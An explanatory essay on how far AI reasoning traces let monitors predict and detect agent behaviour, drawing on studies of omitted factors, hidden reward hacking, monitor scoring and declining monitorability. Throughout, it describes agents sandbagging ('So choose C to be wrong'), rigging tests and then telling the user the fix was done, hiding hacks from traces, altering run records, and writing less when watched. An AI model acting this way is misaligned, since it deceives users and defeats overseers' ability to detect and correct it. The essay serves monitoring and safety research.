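They used one batch of traces to decide which facts passed this test and another to calculate the scores. Using the same batch for both would have inflated R and lowered the scores for facts that passed by luck, which would have exaggerated the omissions.

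The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that needed a trace, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never gave either as a reason, so both scores were close to zero. Models often restate the whole record at the start of a trace, but restating a fact counted only if the model then used it in its reasoning. A language model did the labelling and agreed with human labels 93% to 95% of the time. On another medical dataset, which covers 48 diseases, the traces also gave sex and age as reasons far less often than they influenced the diagnosis.

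These omissions can't come from the model rationalising a diagnosis it had already reached, because it almost never gave that diagnosis without a trace. But the model might have needed the trace only for the rest of the case and taken the patient's sex into account at the end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took traces the model had written without being told the patient's sex and stopped them at the commitment point, where the model's preferred answer stopped changing. They then added the patient's sex to the prompt and asked for an immediate answer.

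They also froze the activations the model had stored for each token of the trace. Otherwise, the network would have reprocessed the same words in light of the new fact, and the trace would no longer have recorded reasoning done without it. With everything frozen, adding the patient's sex had only about 7% of its usual effect, and adding the thyroxine entry about 14%. Most of the influence seems to have passed through the reasoning, which puts these omissions at Level 2.

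The test may understate the effect a late addition could have. By the commitment point, the written reasoning already favours one answer, so a new fact has to outweigh that text to change the diagnosis. Still, the result is hard to explain if the model used the patient's sex only at the last moment.

Bürger and colleagues suggest three ways a fact could affect the reasoning without appearing in it. It might bias many steps slightly. The model might use it implicitly, for example by applying the normal range of a blood test for women without saying so. Or the model might reason about it internally and write nothing down. Only the last resembles concealment, and the experiments don't show which of the three occurred. Doctors also apply the right reference range without stating it, so some omissions may be harmless shorthand.

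The results narrow Emmons and colleagues' claim without refuting it. A trace can be necessary and still leave out something important, but nobody has shown this for a factor that requires long, dedicated reasoning. Bürger and colleagues tested models of at most 31 billion parameters on harmless tasks, so a leading model with a harmful plan may behave differently. Their results do cast doubt on copying, the original explanation of the hint experiments. Two of the smaller models sometimes gave the hinted answer only when they wrote a trace, and those traces also disclosed the hint too rarely, so copying can't be the whole explanation in those cases.

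### What a missing reason does to a forecast

In the invented deadline example, 205 of the 250 traces that led to an edit didn't include the deadline as a reason. If nearly all of them ended with "so I'll update the expected value", a monitor could still predict almost every edit.

The missing reason matters when circumstances change. If the user postpones the release, the agent edits tests in 10% of runs instead of 25%, which someone who believed the stated reasons would not expect. If the agent cites a rounding error in most traces, a developer might correct the rounding and then be surprised that the agent edits tests just as often before the next deadline. The developer needs to compare runs with and without the deadline to foresee either result, because the traces don't contain that comparison.

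An omitted factor can also make the forecast of a single run wrong if it acts after the reasoning. If the deadline shapes the reasoning, the agent's conclusion already reflects it, and a monitor can use that conclusion to predict the action. If the deadline acts later, the agent may write "so I'll fix the function" and edit the test anyway. The frozen-trace experiment suggests that most of the influence of the two thyroid facts came before the model settled on its answer. If a deadline raised the rate of test edits by 15 percentage points, and similarly only 7% of its effect came after the agent settled on its answer, that later effect would account for about one point.

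Correctly predicting a model's actions isn't enough to detect some kinds of misbehaviour. In sandbagging, a model deliberately fails a test of dangerous abilities by giving ordinary wrong answers. A monitor might predict every one of them from the trace without showing whether the model was unable to answer or unwilling. The developer needs to know which, so the monitor fails if the trace leaves out the reason.

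Bürger and colleagues distinguish predicting an outcome, such as whether an agent cheats, from identifying what influenced it. All the failures they found were failures to identify influences. They say earlier studies also found failures to predict outcomes, but only on tasks where the model didn't need its trace. The medical results are therefore not evidence that monitors fail to predict actions that a model can reach only by writing out its reasoning.

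### When the action is missing too

A trace can also leave out the action itself, which leaves a monitor with much less evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, includes a test of how training can produce such traces (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Google studied reward hacking, which means earning a reward in training without doing the task as intended, for example by rigging a test. It analysed a small training run, separate from any model it has released, that put pressure on the reasoning text as well as the answers.

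The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. A monitor that relied on finding the hack in the trace would have missed these. Solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% rarer. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

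Someone who read only the traces might have concluded that the model was hacking less. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that pressure on the text caused the decline in mentions. But the decline appeared in only one small run, and nearly two thirds of the hacks still left a sign in the trace at the end of that run.

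The pressure presumably works best on hacks that need no written planning, and models can carry out more of these hacks as their unwritten reasoning improves. Some models can also shape their traces on request. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability, although the benchmark didn't exist when Google released the model.

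## The argument from human rehearsal to AI reasoning, premise by premise

People also leave causes out of their explanations and details out of their rehearsals. If an agent's trace relates to its actions as a person's rehearsal relates to theirs, research on people could tell developers where traces are likely to mislead. The argument goes as follows:

1. People who rehearse an act covertly use some of the same machinery as people who perform it.
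2. Rehearsed acts still differ from performed ones in systematic ways.
3. A reasoning trace stands to an agent's action as covert rehearsal stands to a person's act.
4. Therefore, traces will predict agents' actions in part, and will fail in similar places.

Optimists and sceptics about reasoning traces both need the analogy in the third premise, although optimists will stress the shared mechanisms and sceptics the systematic differences.

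### What the human evidence supports

The claim that rehearsal and action share machinery is true in a weak form. Inner speech reduces the brain's response to a matching sound, and inner and attempted speech share a representation in the motor cortex. But most of the brain network for imagined movement lies outside the network for real movement.

Sharing mechanisms with action doesn't necessarily make rehearsal a good predictor of action either. The experiments on imagined touch showed that the brain's prediction of how a movement will feel can be just as strong when the movement never comes. Rehearsal would reveal whether someone will act only if the shared mechanisms included whatever determines whether they act.

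There is better evidence that rehearsal differs systematically from action. Tongue-twisters recited silently lose some detail about sounds, and counting backwards slows an imagined movement far more than a real one. A forecaster who knows about systematic differences can correct for them, so they are less of a problem than they sound.

### Comparisons with inner speech

Philosophers and psychologists have compared language models' reasoning with inner speech, but most of them asked whether models think or introspect, not whether reasoning traces predict actions.

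In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers compares a model that writes out intermediate steps to a person thinking out loud, and a model that uses such steps without showing them to a person using inner speech. Chalmers notes that traces are often inaccurate and probably omit a lot. Human psychology may also be a poor guide to AI systems in general. But Chalmers expects that an AI system that wants something will, like a person, tend to do what it believes will bring it about. If so, a trace that accurately states a model's goal and a way to reach it helps predict what the model will do, even if the model is otherwise unlike a person.

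*The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, by the philosopher Buckner, starts from a disagreement about why young children talk to themselves. Jean Piaget thought this was an immature attempt at communication. Lev Vygotsky thought it helped children plan and pay attention, and later became silent inner speech. Buckner proposes that a language model could serve as inner speech in a larger system that includes vision, memory and movement. In one robot from Google, descriptions of the scene, plans and reports of success all go into a shared text. When a block was too heavy to lift, the system generated a suggestion to look for a lighter one. Because the text in such a system helps control what the system does, it is better evidence for predicting behavior than a mere resemblance to human speech would be.

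Buckner also describes evidence that reasoning doesn't depend on inner speech. People who report little inner speech do worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but they can still do both, and they seem to switch between tasks about as well as other people.

Two experiments compared models' words with people's. In *Private speech*, Liang, Tay and Dennis had GPT-4o play someone building with blocks alone. They sorted its remarks to itself using a scheme developed for children, and reported similarities to human self-talk. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared students' spoken steps with a model's attempts to continue them, and describes the models in its subtitle as "Overly Coherent, Verbose, and Confident". Both experiments tested how well a model imitates human self-talk when prompted to, so they are weak evidence about the traces that models write for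 their own use.

Mann and Gregory (2024), in *Might text-davinci-003 Have Inner Speech?*, count something as inner speech if it is structured like language, produced internally by an agent, and accessible to that agent. They asked an early chatbot for only the last word of the second line of "Jingle Bells". A person would recite the line silently and say "sleigh", but the chatbot answered "bells". Mann and Gregory remain very reluctant to attribute inner speech to the chatbot, which they regard as an advanced autocomplete system. Modern reasoning traces fit more of their definition because the model generates the text and can read it back, but it is debatable whether written text counts as internal.

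In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan find traces reminiscent of human introspection. They use a "lightweight" account of introspection. As Zakharova describes it in *Missing the Subject*, this account requires only that a system represent its own mental states in a way that can guide its behavior. Zakharova argues that it misses what is essential to introspection. That may be right, but someone forecasting what an AI will do needs only the link between those representations and its behavior.

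### Deciding and rehearsing

These comparisons don't show that a trace is like a rehearsal, because people use inner speech both to rehearse words and to decide what to do. The participants who recited tongue-twisters were rehearsing, but most of what agents write in their traces is closer to deciding.

When the agent with the failing test writes that it could change the expected value, it only describes the edit, so human intentions and hypothetical choices are a better comparison than covert rehearsal. If it drafts the exact command in its trace, it produces the same text that would make the edit in a tool call, which is a close match for covert rehearsal. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It likens chain of thought to explaining something to oneself, and tree search, in which a model explores several lines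 of reasoning before choosing, to mental simulation.

The analogy therefore covers only part of a typical trace, and it faces further objections even there.

### A trace is already output

An agent writes every word of its reasoning trace, whereas a person rehearsing a sentence doesn't say it. Findings about how people inhibit imagined movements therefore don't apply to traces. As Chalmers suggests, thinking out loud is a closer match than silent speech.

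Human rehearsal and AI reasoning can still be compared by function. In both, an act is represented without having its usual effect on the world. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) rejects most comparisons between traces and human thought, but it also distinguishes tool calls from the rest of a trace. It describes tool calls as commitments to the outside world, which may be irreversible and must be in a form the receiving tools can process. The rest of a trace only has to be useful to the model.

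There is also some evidence of an internal state that precedes the text and can differ from it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-70B could tell when someone else had written the start of its answer. When the model chose a topic in response to an open-ended prompt, it correctly reported that the answer was its own. The researchers then replaced its stored activations for the prompt with those from a prompt about a specific topic, such as haggis, and the model reported that someone else had started the answer. The opposite swap made it accept a beginning that it hadn't written. The model seems to compare the text with a stored intention, much as the brain compares a sensation with a prediction. But knowing the intended topic of an answer is far from enough to predict whether an agent will delete a file.

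### The trace feeds into the action

A person can rehearse a sentence and then speak without consulting the rehearsal, but an agent's software includes the reasoning trace in the input the model uses to compute its action. When researchers gave an agent dealing with a locked file the reasoning written for an unlocked one, it often moved the locked file.

Reasoning traces differ from covert human rehearsal in a way that helps the forecaster. A trace can help produce the action, and a monitor can read the same words that the model reads. Human rehearsal also affects later behaviour, for example when people silently practise a speech, but nobody else can read it or replace it with a different one.

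Kambhampati and colleagues draw a more sceptical lesson from the way the trace feeds back into the model. DeepSeek's researchers had been impressed when their model wrote "aha" partway through a problem. A person might say this after a sudden change of mind, but the model's next step differs from the one before only in having that extra word in its input. This is a good reason not to assume that "aha" reports an insight. The word may still matter, though, because the activations that led the model to write it may have changed as the trace grew, and it can affect what the model writes next.

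### Long problems and working memory

The best reply to sceptics is that a model can't solve long problems without its trace. As Korbak and colleagues argue, a transformer can return a result from its last layers to its first only by writing it down. Suppose a problem takes D steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a network with L layers can do at most one such step per layer. The number of times it must pass a result through written text is then at least

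D / L − 1

rounded up. With 1,000 steps and 100 layers, this is nine.

Psychologists describe a similar role for inner speech. According to one theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, inner speech is the phonological loop, the part of working memory people use when they repeat a phone number to themselves. But people who use little inner speech can reason in other ways, whereas a transformer can carry out a long enough chain of steps only through its trace. In this respect, we should be able to learn more about a model's reasoning from its trace than about a person's reasoning from their inner speech.

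Korbak and colleagues acknowledge limits to the argument. The model could use words with meanings that people can't decode, although its training on human text makes this unlikely by default. It is also unclear whether the most serious harms require long reasoning. Researchers are developing networks that can reason at length in their activations, so these networks would not need to write out their reasoning. Even a trace that a model needs can leave out an important influence, as the medical diagnoses showed.

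### Whether traces are reasoning at all

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a trace need not mean anything to a human reader. On their view, a trace may work as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely. In the notation used earlier,

P(correct answer | x, r) > P(correct answer | x)

and nothing in this inequality requires r to be readable. Strings of nonsense can make a model ignore its safety training, for instance. Buckner describes models that learned to write rows of dots and then solved 94–100% of problems that they couldn't solve without them.

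The main evidence in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) comes from small models that learned to find paths through mazes. The training examples included a record of how a standard search program had found each path, so the researchers could check whether the models' own records were valid. The validity of a model's record was only loosely related to whether its path was correct. When the researchers trained models on mazes paired with records from other mazes, accuracy stayed the same or improved. The paper concludes that relying on reasoning traces for safety monitoring is unwise without better evidence that they correspond to what the model computes.

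Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tested this on word problems that a program can check step by step. In one problem, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the gut), and each salt marsh has 21 manatees. To count a manatee's organs, a valid trace adds the glands to the ilea. A trace that added the 21 manatees to the ilea would reach the same number, but the program would mark it invalid.

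The researchers trained a small model only on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations. Invalid traces accompanied 0.5% of its correct answers on 15-operation problems and 31.6% on 23-operation problems. In about half of the invalid traces on 23-operation problems, a reader could find no error without checking the trace against the problem.

This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know how the model reached its answer. It may not matter for predicting the answer, because the faulty manatee trace still contains the number that the model later uses. Puduppully and colleagues didn't measure how well a monitor could predict answers or test whether the traces caused the answers, and they accept that monitoring can be useful even when traces are imperfect.

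They also trained models on damaged traces. The table shows how often each model answered correctly. A model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time.

| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 (longer than in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
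| Taken from unrelated problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

The model that wrote no trace did better than the 81.7% for unrelated traces. Unrelated traces therefore gave no help, and the model must have solved the short problems without them, so the 81.7% isn't evidence that a trace's content doesn't matter. On longer problems, valid traces made a very large difference, as the working-memory argument predicts.

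The scrambled traces are better evidence for the sceptics. A model trained on traces with the first 30% of sentences scrambled did much better than one trained without traces, even though none of its own traces passed the check. The scrambled part still contained the right names and numbers, and the later sentences were intact, so these traces were hard to follow but not meaningless. Kambhampati co-wrote both papers, and the newer results support a narrower claim than the maze experiments did. A trace can help a model without being a valid or readable argument, but its content matters when the problem is long.

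Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree widely. Kambhampati compares traces to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model reasons "like a human would". In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) take a position between these two, arguing that a system that imitates thinking out loud, tests the results and tries again is reasoning, though its reasoning is brittle and lacks common sense and a grounding in experience.

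A forecaster doesn't have to settle what counts as reasoning, because even mumbling would be useful if it reliably preceded certain actions. Validity alone wouldn't make an argument useful for prediction, since the agent might ignore the argument when it acts.

### Training

Models learn to write traces from human text and from rewards, and this difference from people weakens the analogy most. Human-sounding passages in a trace may be what Kambhampati and colleagues call an imitation of "cultural routines", which a model can reproduce without using them for the same purpose as people. Learning from others doesn't weaken the analogy by itself, since Vygotsky thought that people's inner speech also grows out of speech they learned to use aloud as children.

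Puduppully and colleagues found such a habit. Their model's traces normally included only the quantities needed for the answer, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of planning. Every training question, however, had asked about the last quantity in a chain. When the researchers asked about a different quantity in the same problem, the model sometimes worked out quantities it no longer needed. In problems with extra irrelevant information, the share of correct answers that included unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all of these steps belonged to the chain for the original question, so the model had previously left out unneeded quantities partly because of how the training questions were posed.

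Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage faithful traces. Developers can also change the relation between trace and action in a single training run, as Google's experiment with reward hacking showed, so they can't assume that results from one version of a model will hold for the next. People's habits of rehearsal change too, but a psychologist who measures how long people take to imagine a walk can expect similar results next year.

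### What carries over

The hopeful reading gets more support from how agents work than from the human experiments, because the same network generates both the trace and the tool call. Models may also have some knowledge of their own tendencies. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies (how they would respond), though this varies across models and tasks. Blandfort and Pawar found no such advantage when they asked models how often they would misbehave, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence on privileged access as mixed.

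Some human findings should still transfer. Rehearsal lacks the feedback from acting, and so does a trace written before a command has run. Rehearsal is also better evidence of which act someone has in mind than of whether they will perform it, and agents likewise write about edits they never make. Practice may matter in both cases. People imagine familiar movements more accurately. Phone agents often reasoned well about unfamiliar apps and then acted wrongly, and the word-problem model's traces became less valid on problems longer than those in its training. The causes may differ, so the similarity involving practice is only suggestive.

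Findings that depend on having a body, such as the after-effects of inhibiting a movement and the missing detail about speech sounds, shouldn't transfer to AI agents. It's unclear whether the interference from counting backwards while imagining a movement transfers, because it comes from limits on human attention that may have no equivalent in a transformer. A developer also can't use the size of any human bias, such as how much people overstate their generosity, to correct an agent's trace.

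Barez and colleagues suggest a way to collect some of the evidence needed to test the analogy. A model would forecast what decision its current reasoning will lead to, then compare the forecast with its actual decision. They caution that such a monitor could be as fallible as the reasoning it checks, so independent readers should make forecasts too.

A direct test would give people and agents the same tasks, such as repairing the delivery-date function. The people would think out loud. Independent readers would forecast each next action, some with access to the preceding words and some without. For each decision, the researchers would calculate

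G = accuracy with the words − accuracy without them

If the analogy is right, G should vary across kinds of decision in the same way for people and agents, even after adjusting for how predictable each decision is without the words. If G instead falls for agents mainly where training rewarded an output that conflicts with their reasoning, developers would learn more from studying that training than from studying human rehearsal.

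## What a monitor can infer from a reasoning trace

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures something close to G for agents. It compares how well monitors that saw the reasoning traces, the actions or both identified what the agents had done. The comparison uses 13 evaluations across 24 task environments.

### Tasks with a known answer

Researchers can score a monitor's answers only if they know the correct ones, and they can't look up whether a remark in the prompt influenced a model. The evaluations work around this problem in three ways.

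Intervention evaluations add something to the prompt and check whether the agent's behavior changes. In one, a model answers cybersecurity questions, and in some runs the prompt warns that showing advanced knowledge will prevent its release. If the model does worse with the warning, the warning is the cause, and the monitor should find evidence of that in the traces. One model reasoned about picking a wrong answer on purpose and concluded, "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." Another run ended in a wrong answer with no such reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* points out that nobody can tell whether the motive was missing from that trace or the model got the question wrong by mistake.

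Process evaluations use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem. A model that answers correctly must have used one of these methods, and the monitor has to find it in the trace.

Outcome-property evaluations use outputs that researchers can label reliably. For example, an agent that passes the tests for an impossible coding task must have subverted them. In one trace, the agent considered a trick involving the clock and called it "arguably cheating". In another, it tampered with the tests without mentioning any wrongdoing, then told the user it had implemented the fix.

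### A score that ignores how common misbehaviour is

Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags. Let TNR, the true negative rate, be the share of clean runs that it leaves alone. OpenAI's score is

score = TPR × TNR

A monitor that flags every run catches all the misbehaviour but scores 0, because its TNR is 0. A monitor that flags a random share q of the runs scores q × (1 − q), which is at most 0.25.

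Accuracy would be a poor substitute for the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR). If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. Researchers also want to compare models that misbehave at different rates, and accuracy can change with that rate even if the monitor gets no better or worse at recognising either kind of run. TPR and TNR stay the same in that case, because TPR is calculated only from runs with misbehaviour and TNR only from runs without it.

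In intervention evaluations, OpenAI replaces the true positive rate (TPR) with a ratio like the one Bürger and colleagues used for the medical traces. It divides how often the monitor detects the influence by the smallest possible share of cases in which the influence mattered. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Be Monitored* that this ratio can overstate the monitor's performance.

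In the example of the invented deadline, the agent made 250 edits, and the deadline caused at least 150 of them. If a monitor attributes 175 of the edits to the deadline, the ratio is (175 / 250) / (150 / 250), or about 1.17, which the score caps at 1. But those 175 may include all 100 edits that would have happened anyway and only 75 of the 150 that the deadline caused, so the monitor could have detected anywhere from half to all of those 150. Fu and colleagues recommend reporting both ends of this range. They add that OpenAI researchers published equivalent bounds in October 2026.

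Other laboratories can check much of this work because Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the code for computing the score in April 2026 (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). The release includes a filter that makes the intervention results less sensitive to cases dominated by random variation.

### Reading traces and reading actions

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that saw only the reasoning trace did significantly better than monitors that saw only the actions and final answer, at every level of reasoning effort. The paper calls the action-only monitors' performance "middling". Monitors that saw everything generally did best.

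This is a strong result for traces because the action-only monitors saw the behavior they had to judge. One reason may be that a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as a mistake, and only the trace can distinguish them. The trace should add less when the action is plainly visible. For example, once the agent with the failing test has changed the expected value, a monitor can see the edit in the tool call. The trace matters most before the edit, but these evaluations mostly judged finished runs, so they don't measure how much warning a trace gives.

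The average also obscures some failures. OpenAI found very low monitorability on Scruples, a task that tests whether traces reveal that a model is telling users what they want to hear.

Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. A small model that reasons at length can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and its traces are easier to monitor. Developers could therefore choose the small model and accept the extra computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI's evidence for this trade-off comes from a family of models, each trained only once, and one of the middle-sized models didn't fit the pattern.

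A monitor can also question the agent afterwards, for example by asking "Did you do something sketchy?", with the original trace still in the agent's prompt. This questioning improved monitoring, especially when the agent had reasoned only briefly the first time. It helped less when the monitor saw only the agent's answer and not the new reasoning, so the agents revealed more in their reasoning than in their answers.

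### Options the agent considers and rejects

A monitor with a high score can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 runs and mentions the forbidden act in its trace in 80 of those 100. In 5% of the 9,900 clean runs, the agent mentions the act but rejects it. A monitor that flags every mention raises 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

Suppose another monitor can usually distinguish an option the agent has considered from one it has decided on. It catches 76 of the 100 misbehaving runs and flags only 0.5% of the clean ones.

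| | Flags every mention | Flags only decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving runs caught | 80 | 76 |
| False alarms, on average | 495 | 49.5 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 14% | 61% |
| Score | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.76 × 0.995 ≈ 0.76 |

The two monitors have almost identical scores, although the second would be far more useful to a person who investigates the alarms. Raising the TNR from 0.95 to 0.995 barely changes the score but removes nine tenths of the false alarms.

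To find the share of alarms that are right, we also need the base rate π, the share of all runs in which the agent misbehaves:

share right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − TNR))

If the agent misbehaved in one run in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, only 1.6% of the first monitor's alarms and 13% of the second's would be correct. OpenAI designed the score to ignore the base rate, which makes it suitable for comparing models. A developer deciding whether to interrupt an agent also needs the base rate.

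The absence of an alarm is also evidence. The first monitor raises no alarm in 9,425 runs, and the agent misbehaves in 20 of those, so the chance of misbehaviour falls from 1% to about 0.2% when there is no alarm. The figure is also about 0.2% for the second monitor, so the monitors differ almost entirely in what a developer can conclude from an alarm.

The second monitor misses four more cases than the first but avoids 445.5 false alarms, so it is the better choice unless a missed case does more harm than about 111 false alarms. It is probably better for an agent that edits tests, but a developer might prefer the first for an agent with access to a power grid. A developer can also use the first monitor to select runs and the second, or a person, to examine them.

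A monitor can most easily separate decisions from passing thoughts when the agent states its decision on a marked line, as in the poker study. Otherwise, it has to find the last plan the agent settled on in its reasoning. Waiting longer makes it more likely that this plan is final, but leaves less time to stop the action. A written rejection isn't conclusive either, as Zhang's sessions showed. A monitor that ignores rejected options would miss agents that go on to do what they rejected, which is one way it could catch four fewer cases.

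### Models that need to write less

In OpenAI's early results, reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce monitorability in two of its large training runs, and at first increased it. But by November 2026, OpenAI expected monitoring to become harder. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two abilities that could make traces less useful: reasoning without writing and controlling what the trace contains.

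Unwritten reasoning improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further for its eventual work:

perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ P(next token))

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The link may exist because predicting text often requires working something out on the spot. For example, if a textbook prints the result of a calculation but not the steps, a model can predict the result well only if it can do the calculation without writing the steps out.

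Developers have strong reasons to lower perplexity, because doing so tends to make models more capable in general. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to have less monitorable chains of thought, and asks laboratories to publish the relation for their own models. A correlation across models can't show that perplexity alone reduces monitorability, since models with lower perplexity differ in other ways too.

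The design of the network also matters. A looped transformer runs its layers several times for each token it writes. In the earlier bound, a problem with D steps needed at least D / L − 1 written results in a network with L layers. If the network runs those layers k times per token, this becomes

D / (k × L) − 1

again rounded up. With 1,000 steps, 100 layers and four loops, the minimum falls from nine written results to two. The network can do more between one written token and the next, so less has to appear in the trace.

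GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, according to draganover. That might help explain its large lead over earlier models in AISI's test of unwritten reasoning. Lower perplexity could also have contributed, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

These improvements matter most for misbehaviour that takes many steps to plan, where developers have so far had the best reason to trust traces.

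### Control over what the trace contains

A model might also shape its trace deliberately. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes more than 13,000 tasks that measure this ability. Each task pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain words or add a given word to every sentence.

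The 13 models in the study followed these instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of their traces. The traces often included statements that the model was breaking the instructions, followed by more violations. Larger models did somewhat better, but models did worse the longer they reasoned. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning improved compliance slightly.

凤凰网 reports that when AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, newer models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI observed this behavior only in tests that explicitly asked for it, and published no figures on how often models leave content out in real use.

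It is unclear whether reinforcement learning increases or reduces a model's control over its reasoning. In the earlier study, it reduced one small model's control more than tenfold. In November, OpenAI found that it can increase control, as can training on text written by other models. The small model's reinforcement learning used only mathematics, so a different mix of tasks might explain the difference, but developers can't assume that more training will keep control low.

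Following a style instruction is also different from hiding a plan. A model that fails to avoid capital letters may still leave out an incriminating sentence, or the reverse. OpenAI treats the test as an early warning and accepts that it could overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to hide a plan. OpenAI also describes both unwritten reasoning and control over traces as imperfect proxies for monitorability.

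A model may also be able to hide reasoning that it usually writes out. Anwar and colleagues cite Google's finding that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to. A monitor can learn a lot from such a model's trace as long as nothing in the model's training or prompt encourages it to leave information out.

### Safer models that are harder to monitor

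*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts to assess how AI oversight was likely to change. It forecast that the foundations of oversight would erode unless someone intervened. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that this erosion was happening.

According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind also accepts that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents also write noticeably less reasoning when told they are being monitored. In AISI's tests, recent models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did, but the monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated steps.

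Many models also recognise that someone may be watching. In 96% of runs in one pre-release AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This makes test results harder to apply to real use, because a model that suspects it is being evaluated may write a different trace.

Traces can still be informative when an agent misbehaves. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own runs, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

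Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) raises the possibility that models are becoming safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Whether developers are better off then depends on the number of cases that get past the monitor, which as a share of all runs is

π × (1 − TPR)

With the first monitor in the example, the agent misbehaves undetected in 20 of 10,000 runs. Suppose a newer agent misbehaves half as often, but the monitor catches only 50% of cases instead of 80%. Misbehaviour then goes undetected in 25 runs. The alarms are also less informative. If the monitor still flags 5% of clean runs, only about one alarm in twenty is correct. A decline in misbehaviour can therefore make the remaining cases harder to find.

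### Deliberately poor work

Deliberately poor work is especially hard for a monitor to recognise. In an invented example, a coding agent completes 30% of a set of tasks when the prompt presents them as routine work, but only 20% when it presents them as safety research.

The result of a single task could not reveal this. The agent fails 70% of the tasks even under the more favourable description, and 80% under the other. By the same calculation as for the deadline, the description must account for at least

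(0.80 − 0.70) / 0.80 = 0.125

of the failures on safety research. This is a lower limit, but someone who looked at one failed task would have little reason to suspect anything except a hard problem. To identify a deliberate failure, a monitor would need the trace to reveal the motive or at least the decision to stop trying.

Suppose also that the agent has ethical doubts about the research, and that a monitor misses most of the deliberate failures. The traces may lack the necessary evidence, or the monitor may read a doubt and not connect it with poor work. The first problem would require more informative traces, and better monitors would help only with the second.

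A model can also question a task and still do its best, just as the agent with the failing test can consider an edit and reject it. A monitor that flagged every ethical doubt would repeat the mistake of the monitor that flags every mention, and it might discourage the open objections that developers should want to see.

Comparing many runs can reveal a tendency that individual traces don't show. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need roughly 290 independent tasks under each description. A laboratory can afford that, but the results wouldn't identify which failures were deliberate, and the developer has to think of the right comparison to run.

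### Rewarding informative traces

If training can make traces less informative, it might also make them more informative. OpenAI says it is committed to not directly rewarding or penalizing the reasoning of its leading models during training. Anwar and colleagues propose an exception, a stage of training that rewards a trace for carrying information about the output, but not for looking safe or passing a monitor's check.

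For each prompt, the model writes n traces, r₁ to rₙ, each followed by an output, a₁ to aₙ. The reward for trace i compares how probable its output is after that trace with how probable the output is on average after all n traces:

reward = log₂ [ P(aᵢ | x, rᵢ) / average over k of P(aᵢ | x, rₖ) ]

The researchers then divide by the length of the output. The base of the logarithm only changes the units. Suppose there are four traces, and an edit to the test has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, so the reward before that division is log₂(0.8 / 0.275), or about 1.5 bits. If the edit were equally probable after all four traces, the reward would be zero. The reward estimates the conditional mutual information defined earlier.

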